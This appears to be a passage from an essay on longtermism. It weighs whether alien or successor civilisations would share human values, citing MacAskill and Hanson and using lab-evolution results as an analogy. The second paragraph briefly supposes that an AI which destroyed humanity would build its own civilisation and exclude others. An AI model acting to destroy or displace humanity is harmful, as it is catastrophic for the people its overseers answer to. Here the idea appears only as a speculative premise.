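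The link could be weaker than this, because a universe with enough planets might contain many civilisations even if each planet is very unlikely to produce one. Hanson's model of expanding aliens, which MacAskill cites for his estimate, assumes that hard steps exist, but in *What Is At Stake?* Hanson still expects aliens to control the whole universe within a billion years.

The cause of extinction also matters. MacAskill notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end could also make the planet less habitable, which would reduce the chance of a successor. If AI destroyed humanity, it would probably build its own civilisation and keep aliens out. The question would then be how good that civilisation was compared with a human one.

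### What evolution suggests about other civilisations

Nobody has rerun a civilisation, so applying the biological evidence to one requires inference. In laboratory replays, populations usually became more alike in performance than in genetics. Populations that started out similar also tended to evolve more similarly than those that started far apart, although the sulphide-spring fish show that shared conditions can matter more than ancestry.

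The nearest equivalent of performance for a civilisation is whatever it must do well to survive among rivals. Its details are the features that could vary without putting it at a disadvantage.

| Feature | Resembles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food production, energy supply and military strength | Performance | Groups that fall behind may lose land or trade |
| Accurate physics and engineering | Performance | The laws of nature are the same everywhere |
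| Some way of keeping records | Performance | Large states need one, though it need not be writing |
| A particular language, script or calendar | Detail | Many others would work as well |
| Which group or species is in charge | Detail | Several might be able to fill the role |
| Treatment of animals and others who cannot resist | Detail, unless it affects competition | Cruelty may cost the powerful very little |

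The last row is the most worrying. Lenski's bacterial populations became similar in their ability to grow on glucose, which selection acted on directly, but much less similar in their growth on maltose. A civilisation's treatment of the powerless may be like growth on maltose, in that competition doesn't directly select for it. If so, several civilisations could have equally good engineers and very different ethics. Calling a feature a "detail" here means only that competition doesn't control it, and it may still be extremely important to the people and animals it affects.

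The effect of distance suggests that two human futures would have more in common than a human future and a baboon one, and that an alien future would differ most. This is compatible with MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about human agreement, because even two relatively similar futures would probably both miss the target if it is narrow enough.

The analogy has several weaknesses. Laboratory evolution repeats itself partly because selection works on millions of competing cells. A world government would have no rivals, so one leader's mistake or unusual belief could affect everyone without selection removing it. A civilisation's inventions also change the conditions that favour it, whereas researchers usually keep a flask's conditions constant. Civilisations that influence each other may become similar for reasons that would not apply if they had developed separately.

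People can also aim at a result, which evolution cannot do. Flight evolved several times because it helped animals survive and reproduce, without any animal trying to invent it. Engineers later achieved it within a few generations because they wanted to fly. If people agreed on what a good future was, they might reach it even if competition would never have produced it. But planning might also let them preserve a bad outcome that competition would otherwise have ended.
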